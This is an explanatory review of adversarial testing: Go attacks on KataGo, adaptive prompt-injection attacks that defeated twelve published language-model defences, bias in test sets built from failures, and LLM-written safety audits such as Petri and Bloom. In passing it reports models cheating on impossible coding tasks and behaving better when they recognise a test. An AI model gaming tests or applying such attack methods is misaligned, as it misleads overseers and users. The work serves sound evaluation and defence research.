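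According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. This agrees with what the Go expert did against KataGo, but his remark is weak evidence about any particular program.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he chose an opening that left little open space and then protected his lead, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). This was good conventional play with a head start, so the result reveals little about hidden weaknesses.

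### Image defences that hid the gradient

Some image defences appear robust only because they make the gradient useless, so attacks that follow it fail even though harmful changes to the image still exist. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this can happen. A defence may include a step with no usable gradient, add randomness that changes the gradient each time, or chain so many calculations together that the gradient becomes extremely small or large.

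*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All were meant to withstand attackers with full access to the network, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper developed attacks to overcome each of the three types of hidden gradients.

Another type of attack can expose the problem. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a strong warning sign when attacks without access to the network's internals succeed and attacks with full access fail. More information should never make an attacker weaker, so the attack with full access must be searching badly. Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier showed this pattern after training had flattened its gradients.

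Researchers later used five such signs as a checklist and took a defence's robustness to be real if the defence showed none of them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise. A tester still has to design an attack for the defence in question.

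### Published defences after attackers adapted

The same has happened with language-model defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations had used fixed lists of attacks or general search methods not adapted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues chose a suitable method for each defence, tuned it and gave it plenty of compute, the attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

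For two defences that rely on added instructions, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% on fixed attacks to over 95%. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, it rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that try to detect attacks, the most resistant let 71% succeed. Against MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, the search succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

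Training against a simulated attacker wasn't always enough either. Data Sentinel trains its detector with a minimax objective to catch attackers who adapt, and its developers reported that it missed almost none. The new attack still made the protected model carry out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Nasr and colleagues still think adversarial training can provide meaningful robustness if it searches for new attacks throughout training, but only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

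On a selected set of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer therefore can't treat a failed search as the end of testing. The result doesn't show that a typical person beats the search, because it combines the efforts of many people. The researchers also checked successful attacks by hand, because automatic judges can be fooled.

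The 12 defences were tested on different benchmarks, so we can't use the percentages to rank them. We also can't infer from them how AdvGame would fare. The three outside attacks on AdvGame searched against the finished defender, but they were general methods that Paulus and colleagues had not designed around the defender's training.

### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large resources because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how hard it is to break. A developer may reply that real attackers have limited time and computers, so a defence is worth having if it makes attacks hard enough. The researchers accept that filters usefully block unsophisticated attackers. But breaking encryption would take more computation than anyone can perform, and they don't regard a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster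 of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

In the Go experiments, whether the defence increased the compute needed for an attack depended on how much the program searched. The original ring adversary needed about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to win 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The last adversary in the nine-round series had used about 7,300, counting all earlier rounds, and won 59%, so attacks on a deeply searching program had become harder. At 256 visits, however, the separately trained adversary was winning over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program.

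Finding an attack can take much more work than using it. Wang and colleagues used thousands of GPU-days to find the ring attack, but the Go expert could then carry it out without a computer after some practice. One person can find a prompt that works against a language model, and thousands can copy it. Making attacks harder to find protects a system best when attackers can't share them, or when the developer can change the system before attackers use them.

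Developers can respond by training a detector on the attacks they have seen, which makes those attacks less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026), one of the adaptive benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, reruns its search against the improved detector, so the attacker can adapt to whatever the developer has deployed. The two strongest defences in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where an agent may get the information it passes to its tools, such as the address for an email. Because they don't rely on recognising malicious text, an attacker gains much less by rewording it.

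## Building an evaluation from environments an adversary found

An adversary's search produces levels or prompts on which an agent failed. Developers often turn these into a test set because they are harder than random cases. But a test can overfit to the adversary just as an agent can. Some of the failures may be due to chance, which makes the agent look worse than it is. The cases may also reflect one agent's weaknesses, which makes the test harder for that agent and similar agents than for others. And if the adversary has stopped finding failures, a weak agent looks safe.

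### Failures that happen by chance

Suppose an agent solves each of 10,000 levels 95% of the time. No level is harder than any other. A tester who runs the agent ten times on each level should expect roughly these results:

| Successes out of ten | Number of levels |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5,987 |
| 9 | 3,151 |
| 8 | 746 |
| 7 | 105 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 5 or fewer | 1 |

The worst 1% consists of the 11 levels with six successes or fewer and 89 of those with seven. The agent averages about 69% on these 100 levels. If the tester runs the agent on them again, the average returns to about 95%, because the levels were never hard. A developer who trained the agent on the 100 levels between the two runs might credit the training with a 26-point gain that would have appeared without it.

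Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. As *MUSE* (2025) explains, extreme results are more likely to be selected even when noise produced them, so they tend to overstate the true effect. More runs per level reduce the bias but don't remove it. With 100 runs on each level instead of ten, the worst 1% would still show only about 88%.

Language-model developers who collect failures face the same problem. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a program if a model wrongly predicts its result in at least one of four attempts. A program that the model predicts correctly 99% of the time has a 3.9% chance of being kept, compared with 93.8% for one it predicts correctly half the time. But easy programs usually outnumber hard ones. If there were 950 of the easy kind and 50 of the hard kind, the filter would keep about 37 easy programs and 47 hard ones, so 44% of the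 collection would be programs the model almost always predicts correctly.

### Running the worst levels twice

The test that Rutherford and colleagues used to compare training methods corrects for this bias. It estimates CVaR, here the average success rate on the worst α% of levels:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
2. Run the trained agent ten times on each level.
3. Find the α% of levels with the lowest success rates. If α is 1, that means 100 levels.
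4. Run the agent again on those levels and report the second success rate, not the first.

Rutherford and colleagues repeat this for every training seed and for several values of α. They prefer this procedure to the usual test on hand-designed levels, because those levels are chosen arbitrarily and don't show whether training has made an agent robust on the solvable levels where it performs worst. The procedure also tests each agent on its own worst levels rather than another agent's. To compare two methods directly, they run both on the same levels and count how many each solves more often.

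In the example above, the second result of 95% is correct. But when some levels really are harder, the second result can be too high. Suppose the agent solves 100 of the 10,000 levels only 80% of the time and the rest 95% of the time. The true average on the worst 1% is 80%. Ten runs per level are too few to separate the two kinds reliably, so only about 25 of the 100 selected levels would be hard ones. The first result would be about 67% and the second about 91%. If the tester ran each level 100 times in step 2, about 95 of the selected levels would be hard ones, and the second result would be about 81%.

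The protocol also misses failures too rare to appear in the sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a random sample of 10,000 levels contains no failure 37% of the time if one level in 10,000 defeats the agent, and about 90% of the time if one in 100,000 does. Even when a disastrous level appears, it is only one of the 100 levels averaged, so it lowers the result by at most one percentage point. An adversary may find such levels, but its discoveries don't show how common they are.

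### A test built from one agent's failures

Running cases again removes the effect of luck, but a test can still be unfair if all its cases are levels that one agent failed. Suppose agents A and B each fail on 10% of levels, and their failures are unrelated. On a test built from A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 90%. On a test built from B's failures, the scores are reversed. Agent C, trained from the same base model as A, also fails on 10% of levels, but half of its failures are the same as A's. C therefore scores 50% on the test built from A's failures, although it fails no more often than B overall.

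Designers of language benchmarks met this problem when they began to use adversarial filtering, which removes questions that are easy for a chosen model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a filtering method called AFLite, which uses the chosen model to turn each question into a list of numbers. In each round, AFLite trains many simple classifiers on these lists, each on a random part of the data, and removes the questions that a large enough share of the classifiers answer correctly. It stops when a round removes few questions. Phang and colleagues kept the test questions separate, so the classifiers never trained on them.

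They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models, then tested all 18 on every filtered set. Stronger filtering models generally produced tests that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%, so the remaining questions were difficult for more than just the model used to filter them.

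But the models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering. When the filter used the same base model as the model being ranked, none rose and almost all fell several places, except the weakest, which had little or no room to fall. Some of the other changes may have been noise. On the hardest versions of MNLI and a similar dataset, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change the order.

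Filtering with stronger models also left more questions on which people disagreed. Five crowdworkers had labelled each sentence pair, and the benchmark used the majority answer. A model marked wrong on a remaining question may have made a mistake, or may have given a reasonable answer that two of the five people also gave. Combining several filtering models might make the test fairer, but Phang and colleagues point out that it wouldn't solve this problem, which appeared with every filtering model.

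A similar pattern appeared in questions that people had written to fool a model. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, a benchmark of this kind, most models scored near chance. RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had tried to fool, scored markedly lower. This evidence is more limited, since few such datasets exist and only two of the models in the study had been targets.

Results from more recent models show that filtering with one model guarantees little about another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a legal benchmark meant to exclude multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone. The filter ran until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% on the remaining items with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also with the question hidden. The filter had left many clues that Haiku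 could not use but a stronger model could.

### Whether such benchmarks are worth having

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that these tests reward models for being "different without being better". A new model can score well by making fewer errors than the older model whose failures make up the test, or by making different ones. The test contains no questions that the older model answered correctly, so it can't detect the new model's errors on them. Filtering can also remove whole skills from a test if the older model has mastered them.

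DynaBench is a platform on which people write questions to fool a model. Its developers defend this approach by pointing to the faults of ordinary benchmarks: models soon reach the maximum score, exploit accidental clues in the questions, and do well on tests that researchers have tuned them for. Bowman and Dahl agree that these problems are serious, and that adversarial collection guarantees questions that are hard for current models, at least for a while. But they would rather fix ordinary benchmarks with better questions, more careful labels and larger samples. They also see a role for adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool each of several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. Each system is then tested by a search for its own failures, much as the CVaR protocol tests each agent on its own worst levels.

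Selection doesn't always change the ranking. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark that keeps generated questions if they elicit enough bias. When the researchers raised or lowered the threshold for keeping a question, the order of the models hardly changed. However, the test doesn't show whether the order would have changed if different models had supplied the questions.

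Bowman and Dahl's objection matters when somebody uses failures found by an adversary to rank models or to estimate how often they fail. It matters less when a developer only wants to know whether a model can ever produce instructions for a weapon, because one reproducible failure shows that it can, however the tester found it.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is good news only if it would have found some in a worse agent. Attackers that have narrowed to a few tricks and adversaries that got stuck in training can have low success rates against weak agents too. Kaur shows how to calculate what a clean result is worth. Let q₁ be the chance that a search finds a failure if the agent is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the agent is acceptably safe. After n independent searches without a failure,

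new odds that the agent is unsafe = old odds × [ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ]ⁿ

The first two rows of this table use Kaur's illustrative values, and the third adds an adversary that has almost stopped finding failures. Each row starts from a 50% chance that the agent is unsafe.

| Search | q₁ | q₀ | Chance the agent is unsafe after one clean search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds failures mainly in unsafe agents | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 |
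| Finds failures in almost any agent | 0.90 | 0.85 | 40 |
| Rarely finds failures in any agent | 0.05 | 0.01 | 49 |

A tester can estimate q₁ with a positive control, an agent known to have the weakness. In a search for ring attacks in Go, the original KataGo could serve as the control. If newly trained adversaries usually fail to beat even that program, their failure against a repaired version is only weak evidence that the repair worked. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires an agent known to be acceptably safe. The estimate of q₁ can be too high if the agent under test recognises the test and behaves better than usual, while the control does not.

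The number of cases in a clean result can mislead as well. Kaur counts a whole adaptive search as one trial, even if it sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Fixed test sets have a milder version of the problem, since many of their prompts are variants of a few templates. If prompts come in groups of m and the results within a group have correlation ρ, then

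effective number of prompts ≈ n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

If 520 prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. An adversary that keeps rewording one trick produces this kind of group.

### Safety tests written by language models

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used language models to write safety tests. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model receives a short instruction, called a seed, and invents a scenario with simulated users and tools. The model being tested, called the target, acts in the scenario, and a judge model scores what it did. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

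Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 seeds. Two auditors run every seed, and three judges score each of the 362 transcripts, which reduces the influence of any one model. Anthropic says the scores are more meaningful as comparisons between models than as absolute rates, because the rates depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. It recommends trying draft seeds on a few models, including older ones that misbehave more readily. If designers keep the seeds that work on those models, the final collection may miss weaknesses that only newer models have.

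The material an auditor is given can change the result a great deal. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test how often models cheat on impossible coding tasks, with cheating scored from 1 to 10. They ran about 20 audits per condition for each of four pairs of auditor and target. When they gave the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs had almost no cheating with or without the codebase. When the auditor could instead read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase also appeared when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract. The targets were the same throughout, so a developer who saw only one condition could have judged the same model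 nearly clean or seriously flawed.

More realistic tests can make a model look safer for the wrong reason. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic so that models would be less likely to realise they were being tested. This roughly halved how often Claude models said they were being tested, but several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more routine material. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts each scenario from a transcript of a real coding session, so that the auditor has less to invent.

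Models can also have an advantage on tests they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write questions and answers in mathematics and language understanding, then tested every model on every set. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven and compared the result with the same ratio on a benchmark written by people. The models' ratios were higher on their own questions, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Most of the advantage came from wrong answer keys, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Pooling questions from several models, having them correct one another's answers, and giving more weight to sets that agreed with the pool reduced the advantage to almost nothing.

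In safety tests, the judge may be the bigger concern. Anthropic also developed Bloom, which writes many scenarios for a single behaviour and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In its first comparison of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.1 both wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, and Claude models scored best overall. This could reflect better behaviour or a bias towards related models. Simple favouritism can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 4.1 scored among the worst on self-preservation. As a positive control, Anthropic instructed Claude models to show ten unusual behaviours, such as flattery. Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary Claude models in nine cases. In the tenth, the ordinary model showed the behaviour about as often.

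### Comparing attack success rates

Attack success rates from different studies may measure different things even when they have the same name. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published claim that one attack on Llama 2 succeeded for 89% of requests and another for 31%. The 89% figure came from sampling 392 answers to each request and counting a success if the best of them was harmful, while the 31% figure came from one answer per request. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the first attack was better.

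Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the smaller Llama 2 model 160 requests from another study without any attack, sampling 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best attack in that study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The judges were not identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but researchers who propose an elaborate attack should show that it beats repeating the plain request.

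The judge matters as much as the number of attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small models. One attack translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. It ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, under a judge that looks only for phrases of refusal, and last, with 2.7%, under a language model that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They didn't check either judge against human labels for every answer, so they can't give the true success rate.

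Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If α is now the true success rate, then

measured rate = α × (share of real successes the judge detects) + (1 − α) × (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that are equally vulnerable, with a true attack success rate (α) of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge detects 76% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. For the second model, the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, so the second model looks considerably less safe. Researchers can correct for this if they have people label a sample of answers from each model.

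Finally, the requests have to represent the harm being evaluated. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden political requests from the 160-request study and found only one whose answer would clearly break the provider's policy. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the mismatch between the threats a benchmark covers and those a system meets in use. More attempts or a better judge can't close this gap, because no benchmark score shows which threats are missing.

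### A checklist for evaluations

- Use several source models. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) provides a practical example, in which an auditor searched for failures in four models and the researchers kept the 50 most worrying prompts from each. They then ran every model on the whole pool. Designers should also compare the source models' scores with those of models that supplied no cases, as the developers of *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, did to check for filtering bias.
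- Put a random sample beside the adversarial set and report the two scores separately. The random sample estimates how often the agent fails under stated conditions, and the adversarial set shows which failures exist.
- Run every selected case again, several times, and report only the new results. This matters even more when a judge scores the worst moment of a long conversation, as in the audits by Chen and colleagues, because each extra turn gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. People should check the labels of cases that most agents fail.
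- State the search budget, including the number of independent searches, the attempts per case, the computing power and the rule for stopping. Give every agent the same budget, and report how often the same search succeeds against a positive control.
- Replace cases that have become public or entered training data. Bloom writes new scenarios on every run, so Anthropic asks users to cite the configuration file that produced their results. When cases change, run some of the same agents on the old and new versions, so that a harder test doesn't look like a decline in safety. Keep solved cases in a separate set to catch forgetting.
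- Don't train on the test adversary, even on new cases it finds. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test cases under controlled access. The same rule should cover the program that generates them, its seeds and its judge.
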